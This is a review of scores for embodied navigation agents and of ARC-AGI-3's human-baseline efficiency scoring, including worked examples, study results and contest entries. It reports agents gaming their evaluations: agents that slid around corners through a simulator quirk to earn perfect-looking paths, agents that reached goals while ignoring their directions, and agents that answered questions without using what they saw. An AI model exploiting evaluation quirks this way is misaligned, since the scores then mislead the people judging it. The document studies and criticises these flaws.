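SPL measures distance, so turning on the spot doesn't lower the score. In the 2020 version of the Habitat challenge, a yearly navigation contest, a forward step covered 0.25 m and a turn covered 30 degrees. An agent 5 m from its goal could turn a full circle before each of its 20 steps, using 260 actions in all, and get an SPL of 1. If the evaluator counted actions instead of distance, with 20 actions as the reference, the agent would get 0.08.

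Batra and colleagues pointed out that counting distance lets researchers compare robots whose steps and turns differ in size. However, distance doesn't account for time or battery power. They suggested counting actions or energy instead. Evaluators can also cap the number of actions, as in *HM3D-M3* (2026), where turns add no distance but count toward the cap.

It is less clear whether leaving turns out of the score is a fault in a test of intelligence. Looking around before moving is a sensible way to learn about an unfamiliar room, and a score that penalizes it gives agents a reason to rush. But an agent that looks in every direction at every step is gathering information by brute force, and SPL would not show this.

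The last fault on the list was that SPL penalizes the same detour less on longer paths. An unnecessary metre reduces the score to 0.67 when the shortest path is 2 m, to 0.91 when it is 10 m and to 0.97 when it is 30 m. Batra and colleagues concluded that SPL can't be used to compare datasets with very different path lengths, or even different parts of one dataset. An average SPL can therefore easily mislead anyone who treats it as a level of ability.

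Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, trained an agent without a camera, which knew only its own position and the direction and distance of the goal. It reached the goal in 97% of validation episodes, with an SPL of 0.73. Most of those episodes were 2 to 12 m long, and many required only turning towards the goal and walking straight. On paths of 20 to 25 m, the blind agent's SPL was about 0.3, against 0.95 for an agent with a depth sensor. Here the longer paths were harder, so even the direction of the bias depends on whether an agent makes small detours or gets lost.

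Their best agent scored 0.948, close to a perfect score, on the contest's test buildings, which it had never seen. It had trained for 2.5 billion steps in other buildings, which the researchers equate to 80 years of human experience. They suspect it learned regularities in how people lay out homes and offices. The agent did transfer what it learned to new buildings, but SPL, like an action count, doesn't measure how much training that took.

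### Why researchers kept it

The list leaves out the fault that matters most for judging intelligence, which is that the reference path assumes full knowledge of where everything is. Under the 2020 rules, the reference for finding a chair is the path to the chair nearest the start. If one chair is 2 m away behind a wall and another is in plain view 10 m away, an agent that walks straight to the visible chair scores 0.2, though most people would do the same in an unfamiliar house. Liu and colleagues moved SPL to an appendix for this reason.

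Batra and colleagues still kept SPL, because they were defining a task and considered inventing a new score a separate job. They also credited the 2018 recommendations with bringing the field to broad agreement, which a new score would have put at risk. They recommended that if researchers developed a better score for navigation in general, it should replace SPL in object search too.

Researchers have since proposed several replacements, but SPL is still widely used. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) call it a key metric in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, and *OdorSpaces* (2026) uses it as the primary score for agents that track down the source of a smell. The ARC Prize Foundation drew on it for ARC-AGI-3. The paper on the *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent* uses SPL only to measure how much effort a search took, which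 is much easier to defend than using it to make a claim about how the agent found its goal.

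## What navigation agents did under these scores, and the replacements tried

Batra and colleagues listed faults that can be seen in SPL's formula. Researchers found others only when they trained agents to score well and watched what the agents did. Several groups then proposed new scores, most of which fixed the problem that prompted them but left another unsolved.

### Paths no robot could take

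Navigation researchers do most of their testing in simulation, which is faster and safer than using real robots. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) checked whether the results carry over to real ones. They set up cardboard obstacles in a lab room in three layouts and scanned each layout into Habitat, the simulator used in the yearly contest. They then ran nine navigation models on the same routes in both settings, with 45 runs per model in the simulator and 45 on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. The real runs took 40.5 hours.

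The correlation between simulated and real SPL was 0.60, and nine of the 36 pairs of models ranked in opposite orders in the simulator and on the robot. Simulated and real success rates correlated even less, at 0.18, because nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation while their real success rates varied widely. This favours SPL, which could still distinguish models whose simulated success rates were nearly the same.

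Much of the mismatch came from the way Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through the wall. The agents learned to slide around corners, and some of their recorded paths were shorter than the shortest path a robot could take. SPL doesn't distinguish these impossibly short paths from perfect ones, because its cap gives both a score of 1. The real LoCoBot stops when it touches an obstacle, so the agents couldn't slide around corners there.

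Kadian and colleagues also tested the models in a larger set of scanned homes and offices. With sliding on, a model trained with sliding scored 0.66 and one trained without it scored 0.68. With sliding off, they scored 0.35 and 0.59. Both had a depth sensor, but they were also trained with different amounts of random movement error, which may explain part of the gap.

To improve the simulator, the researchers tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of movement error. The best combination had no sliding and no movement error. It raised the correlation to 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success, and reduced the reversals from nine to five. These figures probably make the simulator look better than it is, because the researchers chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine models. With only nine models, the correlations are also very uncertain. A rough 95% interval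 for the SPL correlation is −0.1 to 0.9 with the original settings and 0.5 to 0.97 with the best settings. The evidence of sliding itself is much stronger, because it is visible in the recorded paths.

Testing agents in unfamiliar buildings, the usual safeguard, would not have caught this, because every simulated building had the same physics and sliding worked just as well in a new one. New tasks can expose an agent that has memorized answers, but not one that relies on a quirk all the tasks share. Sliding remained in use after the problem was discovered; Liu and colleagues list it as enabled in the settings for their 2026 tests of object search.

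### Shorter or sooner

SPL can also mislead when a robot does exactly what its designers want. A *point-turn* robot stops, turns on the spot and drives straight on. A *unicycle* robot can also turn while moving, so it can sweep around an obstacle in a curve. The curve is slightly longer than a tight corner but usually quicker, because the robot doesn't stop. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, argued that SPL unfairly favours the point-turn robot, and proposed a score for each episode that counts seconds instead of metres:

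SCT = S × T / max(C, T)

S records success as it does in SPL, C is the time the agent took, and T is the fastest possible time. Finding T is harder than finding a shortest path. The researchers estimated T with a planner that samples points on a map of the building, links them into collision-free routes and keeps improving the quickest one.

They trained one point-turn agent with four actions and two unicycle agents, one with six actions and one with 15. All had the same top speed and turning speed. Each agent was trained once with a steady reward for getting closer to the goal, and once with that reward fading to zero, which left a bonus for arriving and a small penalty per step. They tested the agents on 497 episodes in seven unfamiliar buildings. Scores in the table are multiplied by 100, and the last two columns cover only the 87% of episodes in which all six versions succeeded.

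| Agent | Reward | Success | SPL | SCT | SPL, shared successes | SCT, shared successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-turn | Steady | 94.2 | 88.4 | 65.8 | 95.1 | 71.3 |
| Point-turn | Fading | 94.0 | 87.9 | 66.0 | 94.9 | 71.8 |
| Unicycle, 6 actions | Steady | 93.2 | 82.8 | 82.2 | 90.7 | 90.4 |
| Unicycle, 6 actions | Fading | 98.8 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 91.6 | 93.7 |
| Unicycle, 15 actions | Steady | 94.4 | 83.3 | 81.4 | 89.7 | 88.4 |
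| Unicycle, 15 actions | Fading | 95.8 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 91.1 |

When both are trained with the fading reward, the point-turn agent and the six-action unicycle have almost the same SPL over all episodes, at 87.9 and 88.1, because the unicycle arrives more often but takes longer paths. The restricted columns compare them only on the shared episodes, where both always arrived. On those episodes the point-turn agent scores higher on SPL, at 94.9 to 91.6, but lower on SCT, at 71.8 to 93.7.

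Dividing SPL by the success rate gives a similar answer here, but it can mislead if two agents succeed in different episodes. Suppose one agent succeeds only in five easy episodes, with an efficiency of 0.95 in each. Another matches it in those five and also succeeds in five hard ones, with an efficiency of 0.7 in each. The second agent averages 0.825 over its successes, so it looks less efficient even though it did at least as well in every episode. Comparing the agents only on episodes where both succeed avoids this problem but ignores the hard episodes.

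Yokoyama and colleagues also tested both kinds of agent on a LoCoBot in an apartment, running each agent three times on each of two routes. The unicycle agent averaged 48 seconds and the point-turn agent 74, though the unicycle agent's path was slightly longer (6.95 m against 6.81 m). The point-turn agent scored higher on SPL, 91 to 89, while the unicycle agent scored higher on SCT, 57 to 37. Twelve runs is a very small sample, but the difference in time is large.

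SCT is clearly the better score for choosing a delivery robot, but less clearly better for judging intelligence. The researchers graded the point-turn agent against the fastest time for a unicycle, a time it can't match however well it chooses its route. Most of its 22-point deficit on the shared episodes probably comes from the moves available to it.

The simulated clock also left out thinking time, advancing one second per decision however long the computer took. This can hide large differences in speed. Liu and colleagues tried using GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to identify the objects in view for their navigation agent. When given the true distance to the goal, the agent succeeded in 81.4% of episodes, compared with 78.6% using the researchers' own small model. But each step took 9 to 17 seconds instead of one. Neither SPL nor a clock that counts decisions would measure that delay.

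### A reference that has to search

The fastest time and the shortest path both assume a planner that already knows where the goal is. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second version of SPL, which divides by the path length of an expert program that had to search the same house. The program explores by heading for *frontiers*, the edges of the area it has seen, until it can approach a suitable object. It recognizes the object without error because it reads the simulator's labels.

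Suppose a fridge is 4 m away by the shortest path, and the expert walks 12 m because it looks in two other rooms first. An agent that also walks 12 m scores 0.33 under SPL and 1 under the new version. The new score is fairer to an agent in an unfamiliar house. On one benchmark, the new reference raised the score of the researchers' own agent from 36.5 to 50.7 out of 100. When the agent had perfect information about the objects in view and the distance to the goal, its score rose from 48.8 to 68.1.

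However, when Liu and colleagues compared six systems on three benchmarks, the new reference didn't change the rankings on any of them.

The cap at 1 now causes a different problem. An agent that reasons that fridges are usually in kitchens might walk only 5 m. It would score 0.8 under SPL, compared with 0.33 for the agent that walked 12 m, but both would score 1 under the new version. The expert explores the same way whatever the object, so an agent can get full marks by searching systematically without knowing anything about fridges. Common sense about houses is surely better evidence of generalization, but it doesn't raise the score further. Letting scores exceed 1 would restore the difference, though a lucky guess would score just as high.

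A single run by an expert is also a noisy reference. With the ten identical doors, for example, an agent that opens them in its own random order averages only 0.775 against one run by an equally uninformed expert. The expert sometimes finds the prize early by luck, and because of the cap, the agent's own lucky runs don't make up for it. On one of the three benchmarks, the expert also failed in 24% of episodes, and in those episodes the reference, as defined, is the length of an unsuccessful search.

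### When the search is too short

SPL, SCT and the frontier-expert version all treat less exploration as better, provided the agent succeeds. That is wrong if the task is to establish that something isn't there. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VLN-NF*, built a test of this from existing instructions for household robots. For example, a language model changed an instruction to go to the laundry room and turn off the exhaust fan into one to go there and sit on a stool, and an object detector checked that the room contained no stool. Half of the instructions in the test name an object that isn't in the room. The agent has to find the room, look around and decide whether the object is there.

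An agent could announce from the doorway that there is no stool. It would be right, and its path could hardly be shorter. Su and colleagues designed a score called REV-SPL to stop agents from profiting by this. For one episode, it is:

R × D × C × ℓ / max(p, ℓ) × min(1, p/ℓ)

R is 1 if the agent reaches the room, and D is 1 if its decision is correct. C is coverage, the share of the room's labelled objects that came into the agent's view. p is the distance the agent walked while exploring the room, and ℓ is the length of a reference exploration. The last two factors multiply to the shorter of the two lengths divided by the longer, so exploring half as far as the reference lowers the score as much as exploring twice as far.

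Suppose the reference exploration of the laundry room is 8 m long and the room has 20 labelled objects. Four agents reach the room and correctly report that it has no stool.

| What the agent does | Distance | Objects seen | Score without coverage or the short-search penalty | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glances around near the door | 2 m | 12 | 1.00 | 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 |
| Looks around most of the room | 10 m | 18 | 0.80 | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 |
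| Goes over the room twice | 16 m | 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 × 0.50 = 0.50 |
| Picks a spot with a full view | 2 m | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 × 0.25 = 0.25 |

REV-SPL rightly moves the first agent from joint first place to last. But the fourth agent saw everything in the room, so its report was fully justified, and it still scores half as much as the agent that searched the room twice. This could easily happen in practice, because when an instruction mentions a landmark, such as a chair beside the missing object, the reference visits every viewpoint in the room from which the original object was visible, even though one good look beside the chair might have been enough. As printed, the formula also applies when the object is present, so an agent that spots it immediately loses credit for not looking at everything else.

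Su and colleagues built their own system for the task. With GPT-3.5, it reached the right room and made the right decision in 37.6% of episodes, and its REV-SPL was 6.1 out of 100. With GPT-4o, it did both in 41.4% of episodes and saw slightly more of each room, but its REV-SPL was 5.6 because it explored more than twice as far. They regard the lower score as a proper penalty for wandering, though a user who mainly wanted correct answers would choose the GPT-4o version.

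The length factors have a large effect on these results. With GPT-3.5, average coverage was 82%. If coverage was similar in the episodes that the system got right, correct decisions and coverage alone would give a score of about 31, so differences from the reference length must have removed about four-fifths of that. A score that depends this much on matching one program's search length is a poor guide to whether an agent had good grounds for its answer.

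### Reaching the goal by the wrong route

SPL can also reward an agent for ignoring its directions. In Room-to-Room, a test where agents follow written directions, every described route is a shortest path, so an agent that just heads for the goal can appear to be following the directions. In *Stay on the Path*, Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) made a harder test by joining pairs of routes. The new routes average about 20 m, while the shortest path from start to goal averages about 10 m. In one example, an agent that ignores the route and goes straight to the goal gets an SPL of 1.0, while an agent that follows the route closely gets 0.17. A person may have a good reason to describe a longer route, such as keeping a rescue robot away from a part of a building that could collapse.

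Jain and colleagues proposed a score called CLS, short for Coverage weighted by Length Score. It checks how near the agent came to each point on the described route. A point counts as 1 if the agent passed through it, and less the further away the agent stayed. The average over all points is the coverage. An agent that covers half of a 20 m route should have walked about 10 m, and the score falls if it walked more or less:

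CLS = coverage × expected length / (expected length + |expected length − actual length|)

With a coverage of 0.5, an agent that walked 10 m scores 0.5 and one that walked 20 m scores 0.25. In the earlier example, the agent that went straight to the goal gets a CLS of 0.23 and the one that followed the route gets 0.87.

The researchers then trained one agent to reach the goal and another to reach it while also earning a high CLS. In unfamiliar buildings, the first had the higher SPL (10.2 versus 7.7 out of 100) and the second had the higher CLS (34.6 versus 20.4). When the researchers deleted all but the last five tokens of each instruction, the second agent's CLS fell to 25.3, but the first agent's stayed at 20.4. The first agent evidently made little use of the directions to follow the route. But the second agent scored 23.0 with no instructions, which is more than the first scored with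 complete ones. A higher CLS is therefore not enough to show that an agent understood its directions, because it may just have learned how the described routes usually go.

CLS also ignores order. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, give the example of a robot told to collect a newspaper from the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. A robot that visits the bedroom first can't do the job, but it covers the same points. Their alternative, nDTW, pairs up the points of the two paths in order, choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance between partners, and converts that total to a score:

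nDTW = exp(−total distance / (number of points on the described route × success radius))

Suppose the starting point, the front door and the bedroom are all 6 m from each other, and the success radius is 3 m. The described route has four points, because it returns to the start. For a robot that visits the door and bedroom in the wrong order, the best pairing leaves two mismatches of 6 m, so nDTW is exp(−12/12), or 0.37. A robot that visits them in the correct order gets an nDTW of 1, while CLS gives both robots 1.

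Ilharco and colleagues asked nine people to imagine telling a robot to follow a given route, then rank a set of paths by how much they would want the robot to take each one. They repeated this for many sets. A version of nDTW that scores failures as zero agreed with the rankings better than SPL did in 219 sets, and worse in 17. This is good evidence that the score captures similarity between paths, but it isn't evidence about understanding language, because the raters compared lines on a grid and the paths were randomly generated.

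The training experiment by Ilharco and colleagues also shows how unreliable SPL is on this question. On the longer routes, an agent trained to follow the path had an SPL of 21.4, against 15.0 for one trained only to reach the goal. In the earlier experiment by Jain and colleagues, the agent trained only to reach the goal had the higher SPL. Ilharco and colleagues attribute the gap in their own results to the route-following agent's paths being closer in length to the described routes, but an agent can match a route's length without following it. Another rival score, which checks whether each move exactly matches the described one, was even less reliable. It gave 16.5 to random walks and less than 10 to both trained agents.

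### Taking the evidence away

SCT measured efficiency in seconds instead of metres. The other replacements mainly changed the reference that the agent was compared with, to an expert's search, a sweep of a room or a described route. None of them directly measured what an agent understood. The best evidence on that came from experiments that changed the agent's working conditions, as when Jain and colleagues cut the instructions and Kadian and colleagues turned off sliding.

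*Answering Without Arriving* applies the same method to agents that explore a house and then answer multiple-choice questions about what was visible along a set route. One agent reached none of its 200 targets and travelled about a metre on average, yet it answered 45.5% of the questions correctly. Guessing would have given about 33%, but the same model answered 45.4% correctly without seeing any images, so the agent's above-chance score is not evidence that it learned about the houses. When the researchers replayed the correct route and supplied the relevant views, the model answered 57.4% correctly.

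## How ARC-AGI-3 compares agents with first-time human players

ARC-AGI-3 adapts its score from SPL but replaces the shortest path with the number of actions people needed when they played the same game for the first time. This avoids comparing an agent that has to explore with a planner that already knows the way. It also makes the score depend on who those people were, how many of them reached each level and how the formula treats a slow start.

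### The games

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The standard prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the foundation gives people the same prompt.

Each game has at least six levels, which players must complete in order. The first is deliberately easy and works as a tutorial. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The ARC Prize Foundation uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test models that run on their developers' servers, where the games might leak. It keeps the last 55 for its prize competition. Its April 2026 report, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes the private games as much harder than the public ones. But in its current testing policy, the foundation says it expects models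 to score higher on the semi-private games than on the public ones.

The foundation counts actions to penalize blind trial and error, to use one number as a proxy for factors such as data and risk, and to compare AI directly with people. The count covers both exploring a game and carrying out a plan to win it.

### From actions to a score

For each completed level, RHAE divides the human baseline, h, by the agent's number of actions, a, and squares the result. A level can earn at most 1.15, and an unfinished level earns 0:

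level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An agent's score for a game is the weighted average of its level scores, where level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. This score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. The agent's final score is the unweighted average of its game scores.

Suppose a game has five levels, so the weights add up to 15. An agent matches the baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. If it had also matched the baseline on the fourth level, it would have scored 67%.

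The foundation squares the ratio because it considers half marks too generous for an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person. Squaring substantially lowers the scores of moderately inefficient agents.

| Agent's actions, as a multiple of the baseline | Score with a plain ratio | Score with the ratio squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 83% | 69% |
| 1.41 | 71% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
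| 5 | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |

The report is inconsistent about the maximum level score. Its formula applies the 1.15 cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.15², or about 1.32. Its text gives a maximum of 115%, or 1.15, as does ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. *VISTA* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026) both describe the official scoring program as squaring first and then capping, so the maximum is almost certainly 1.15.

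The size of the cap matters for agents near human level. If an agent earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, then with a cap of 1.15 it can take about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%. With a cap of 1.32, it could take 68% more.

An agent reaches the score cap by using only 7% fewer actions than the baseline. Using half as many actions as the baseline earns the same score, so *VISTA* also reports total actions.

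### Clumsy everywhere or lost half the time

RHAE gives a score of 50% both to an agent that finishes every level with 1.41 times as many actions as the human baseline and to an agent that matches the baseline on every level of half the games but completes no levels in the others. The first agent copes better with unfamiliar tasks, because it worked out every game despite wasting some moves, while the second failed to understand half of them.

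A similar tie can occur within a single game. An agent that finishes five of seven levels at the human baseline scores 15/28, or 54%, about the same as one that finishes all seven with 1.37 times the human actions.

SPL has the same ambiguity, and the remedy for both is to publish how much the agent completed alongside its score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) does this for an agent that scored 59.4% on the public games. The agent completed 143 of 183 levels, and on those it typically used 0.77 times as many actions as the human baseline. It probably lost most of its points on levels it never finished, but someone who saw only the 59.4% might think it played inefficiently.

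Because the penalty is squared, the score also changes little when a very inefficient agent improves. An agent that goes from ten times the human number of actions to five times gains three points, while one that goes from twice the human number to parity gains 75. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every frontier model scored below 1%, where even large improvements in play would barely have changed the score.

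### The human study

The foundation first collected human data online during a preview of the benchmark in 2025. It counted only each player's first run, to measure learning rather than memory. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* acknowledges that some people may have played anonymously before logging in. For the full benchmark, the foundation therefore tested people in person at a centre in San Francisco.

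According to the report, 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants came from the general public, and the foundation did not select them for any particular skill. Each played about nine games in a 90-minute session. They were prompted to stop after 20 minutes on a game and had to stop after 30. They received $115 to $140 for the session, plus $5 for each game they solved.

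According to the report, ten people tried each game, but 2,893 attempts at 414 games average about seven per game. Sessions of 30 actions or fewer didn't count as attempts, which may explain part of the gap. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants instead of 486. It also lists the number of plays for each public game, which ranges from 10 to 15 except for one game with 54.

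The foundation often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each game. The typical player did much less well. According to the same list, people finished the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. The list also includes the number of levels that the best players of each game completed. Based on those numbers, the average human score on the public games would be at most about 64%, even with full marks for every completed level. The true average must be lower, because many people who completed a level took more actions than the baseline.

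Critics have fairly objected to the contrast between people's 100% and the models' scores of less than 1%. The 100% records whether anyone in a small group finished a game, while the models' scores also depend on how many actions they took. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* made this point at launch. In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 called the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measures to get the result it wanted. That charge goes too far, since the foundation published its formula and the human replays, which let anyone check the comparison. momom2 also estimated the average human score at 40% to 80%, but the top of that range is too high for the public games.

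### From the second-best player to the median

At launch in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-best human result, and a level could earn at most 100%. This drew complaints that an ordinary person would score well below 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on April 14 the foundation changed the baseline to the upper median and raised the cap to 115%. The upper median is the middle result among the people who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle results if an even number completed it. If four or five people completed a level, for example, the baseline is the third-best result.

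Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The old baseline is 24 and the new one is 30. The person who took 30 actions scores 64% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. The score of an agent that took 120 actions rises from 4% to 6%.

The foundation gave two reasons for the changes. First, at least one level made players choose early without knowing which option was better, and a wrong guess ruled out the lowest possible count however well they played afterwards. With such a demanding baseline, one unlucky guess could dominate the score. Second, under the old cap, someone could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level except one and still score less than 100% overall. The foundation estimated that the two changes together added half a point out of 100 to the scores of both people and AI. The best models were scoring less than half a point at the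 time.

Scores from before and after April 14 are not comparable, because the foundation also replaced 15 of the 25 public games with new versions that day. *Workspace Optimization* adds up the human baselines for those 15 games and finds that the total rose 11%, from 9,215 actions to 10,253. It is hard to say how much of the increase came from the new baseline rule and how much from the edits to the games. In one game, su15, the total fell by 36%. Switching from the second-best result to the median can't lower a baseline if the game and the players stay the same, so something else must have caused that drop, most likely the edits.

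The new rule also makes no difference when only two or three people completed a level, because the upper median of two or three results is the second-best. Only two or three people finished the last level in five of the 25 public games. In su15, only three of 13 players got past the fourth of nine levels, and the remaining five levels carry 78% of the weight. In sp80, two people finished the sixth and last level, so the slower player's action count alone sets the baseline for 29% of the game's score.

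This weakens the foundation's claim that the baseline reflects typical play. The claim holds for early levels, which nearly everyone completes. On later levels, the baseline comes from the few people who coped best with the earlier ones, and it would probably change a lot if the foundation tested another ten people. Writing after the revision, momom2 also complained that the baseline is very noisy, a complaint that applies most to the levels with the largest weights.

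### Stopping at five times the human count

Testing a frontier model without a limit can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the foundation stops an agent on a level once it has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline. The report calls the cutoff's effect on scores negligible, because an agent that needed more actions than that would earn less than 4% for the level.

This is correct for the level itself, but an agent must complete each level to reach the next, so one that runs out of actions on level 2 also gets no credit for levels 3, 4 and 5. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on four levels of a five-level game but needs six times as many actions as the baseline on the other.

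| Level on which the agent is slow | Game score without the cutoff | Game score with the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 87.0% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 80.6% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 67.6% | 66.7% |

The loss is negligible only if the slow level is the last one or the agent is slow on every level. An agent that needed six times the baseline on every level would score 2.8% without the cutoff and 0% with it. The models available at launch were probably about this slow throughout, so the report's claim may well have been true of them. But an agent that experiments heavily at first and then plays well could lose almost its entire score, even though the benchmark is supposed to reward that kind of learning.

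The action limit is also tightest at the start, when the agent knows least. In the public game vc33, the first level takes fewer than five actions. If the baseline for that level were four, an agent would have 20 actions to work out the controls and the goal. Restarting a level also uses an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). People had a time limit but no action limit, so someone who used 30 actions exploring the first level could keep playing.

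The foundation could avoid this by letting a stopped agent start the next level, though the published formula doesn't account for that. It could also set one limit for the whole game, at five times the sum of the human baselines. This would cap total actions at the same number but let an agent that was slow on one level use actions it had saved on others.

### Which of SPL's faults remain

The human baseline removes SPL's assumption of full knowledge. For each game, the foundation separately estimates the fewest actions needed by a player who already understands it. The difference between that estimate and the best run by a first-time player shows how many actions even a good player uses to explore. All of those actions would lower an agent's score under SPL, while RHAE allows an agent about as much exploration as a median player used.

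Counting every action also solves the problem of uncounted turns, since an agent can't look around or test a control without using an action. An agent that nearly finishes a level still earns nothing for it, but it gets credit for the levels it finished earlier, which isn't possible under SPL.

RHAE still penalizes the same mistake more on a short task. One wasted action cuts a level score to 69% if the baseline is 5 actions, but only to 96% if it is 50. The level weights partly offset this, because later levels count more and tend to be longer. In vc33, which has seven levels, an extra action lowers the game score by about 0.8 points on level 6, where the baseline is about 50 actions, and by about 1.3 points on level 1, where it is 4.

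Scores for single games are also very noisy. *Workspace Optimization* ran the same agent twice with the same settings and compared the seven games it completed in both runs. On one game its score rose from 48% to 89%, and on another it fell from 94% to 48%. The average over the seven games changed by only 0.2 points because these swings happened to cancel out. ARC Prize uses a single run for each official result. Averaging over 55 games reduces the noise considerably, but a model's score on any one game is weak evidence of how well it handles that kind of problem.

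### Different knowledge, different incentives

First-time players have to explore, as agents do, but they start with different knowledge. People have spent their lives watching objects move, and many have played video games. They see each game as a coloured picture, while many models work from a grid of numbers. If a model needs extra actions because it can't easily tell that a block of sevens is one object, a low efficiency score doesn't show that it learns rules slowly.

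Battleday and colleagues wrote text versions of five public games, keeping the logic as close to the originals as they could. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored below 1% on the semi-private games, completed every level of all five. The efficiency advantage that people had on the originals also disappeared. The evidence is limited, because the sample is small and some of the spatial logic could not be put into text, but it suggests that part of people's advantage in ARC-AGI-3 comes from being better at seeing what is on the grid.

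The ARC Prize Foundation concludes in its report that neither perception nor the format was holding models back. Its evidence is a variant of one game in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% in a harness from Duke University. This isn't convincing, because the harness let the model run code to extract information from past frames, which could easily have made up for poor perception.

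Human players also had different incentives from AI developers. Players earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing for saving actions, so they had good reason to press keys quickly and see what happened. A developer who knows the scoring formula can design an agent to think for a long time before each action. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model used 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. Some of that gap may exist because the players had no financial reason to save actions. ARC Prize could test this by offering a new group of players a bonus for each action they save.

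## How search programs fared when actions were counted

The exact human baseline matters much less for a program that needs hundreds of times as many actions as any person. Several such programs entered a 30-day contest that the ARC Prize Foundation held in the summer of 2025. The contest used six early versions of the foundation's games, three for developers to practise on and three for testing their entries. The foundation ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. But it also calculated an efficiency score for each entry, so the same runs show how much the choice of score matters.

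### Levels first, actions second

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists results for seven entries. The three test games had 25 levels between them.

| Entry | Method | Levels | Actions | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Search guided by a neural network | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Search over a map of screens | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Search over a map of screens | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
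| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play with some rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play plus a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model, crashed often | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

StochasticGoose, the winner, trained a small network during play to predict which actions would change the screen. In the public game vc33, it made nearly 350 fruitless clicks before it learned what was clickable. Blind Squirrel, in second place, kept a map of the screens it had seen and dropped actions that changed nothing or led in a loop. It also trained a network to rank actions by how close they seemed to bring it to the next level. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both methods as informed search, which explores as many options as possible to find a winning combination by chance.

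Ranking by efficiency score would have kept StochasticGoose first but moved Fluxonian from fifth to second. Tomas Engine, which finished a single level in 79 actions, would have ranked above a program that finished 12 levels. Its score of 3.70% equals full marks on one level of a nine-level game, averaged over three games. The score penalizes programs that search heavily, but few people would call Tomas Engine a better player than the program that finished 12 levels.

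### How the graph explorer works

The third-placed entry is the most useful for testing the effect of counting actions, because it uses no training and no language model. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes how it plays.

The program first divides the screen into single-colour patches. It ignores anything that looks like a status bar, because a counter that ticks down would make every screen look new. In click-based games, it treats each patch as one option instead of each of the 4,096 cells, and sorts the patches into five groups by how much they resemble buttons. It then gives the screen an identifying code and adds the screen to a map, with a link for each action tried there.

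The program picks at random from the untested options in the top group on the current screen. If there are none, it takes the shortest known route to a screen that has one. When it has tried every option it can reach, it adds the next group. It never infers what the game is about, but it does rely on the game being fully visible and on the same action always having the same effect.

The contest allowed eight hours of play at ten actions a second, or up to 96,000 actions per game. Over five runs, the explorer solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels across all six games within that limit. Because of a bug, the official contest run solved 12 private levels instead of a median of 16. The program didn't record an action as tested if it reset the game, so it sometimes repeated the same action indefinitely.

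With only 4,000 actions per game, the explorer solved 19 levels. Rudakov and colleagues chose that limit to match Fluxonian, which had to wait for a GPT-4.1 call before every action. Under the same limit, random play solved six private levels and Fluxonian solved five. This comparison is now badly out of date as evidence about language models. *Schema* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on the semi-private games in September 2026, and ARC Prize reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in a harness that preserved its reasoning between turns. The result is still striking as evidence about scoring, because Fluxonian had the second-highest efficiency score in the contest despite solving fewer levels than random play.

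### What the explorer's runs would earn today

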